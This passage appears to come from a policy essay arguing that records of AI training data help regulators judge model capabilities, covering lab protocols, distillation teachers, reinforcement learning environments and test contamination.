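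Records of what the training data contains provide information that compute and token counts do not. Two models with the same FLOP and token counts could differ greatly in their biology capabilities if one developer had trained on laboratory protocols and the other had filtered them out. The records would give a regulator a reason to test first whether the model trained on protocols could help someone make a weapon, though they would not prove that it could.

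Data records can also show where a model's abilities came from. For a distilled model with a low compute total, the teacher's name may be the best available warning that the model is more capable than the total suggests. Reinforcement learning environments, which ChinaTalk lists among the things that followers can reuse more cheaply, are worth recording for the same reason. A few thousand well-designed tasks might account for more of a model's skill than a trillion tokens of web text.

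Interpreting loss figures and test scores requires data records, which can show whether a model was trained on the test material. OpenAI notes that loss on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what their training data contained. To compare losses between companies, a regulator would need to know what each model was trained on as well as how much.
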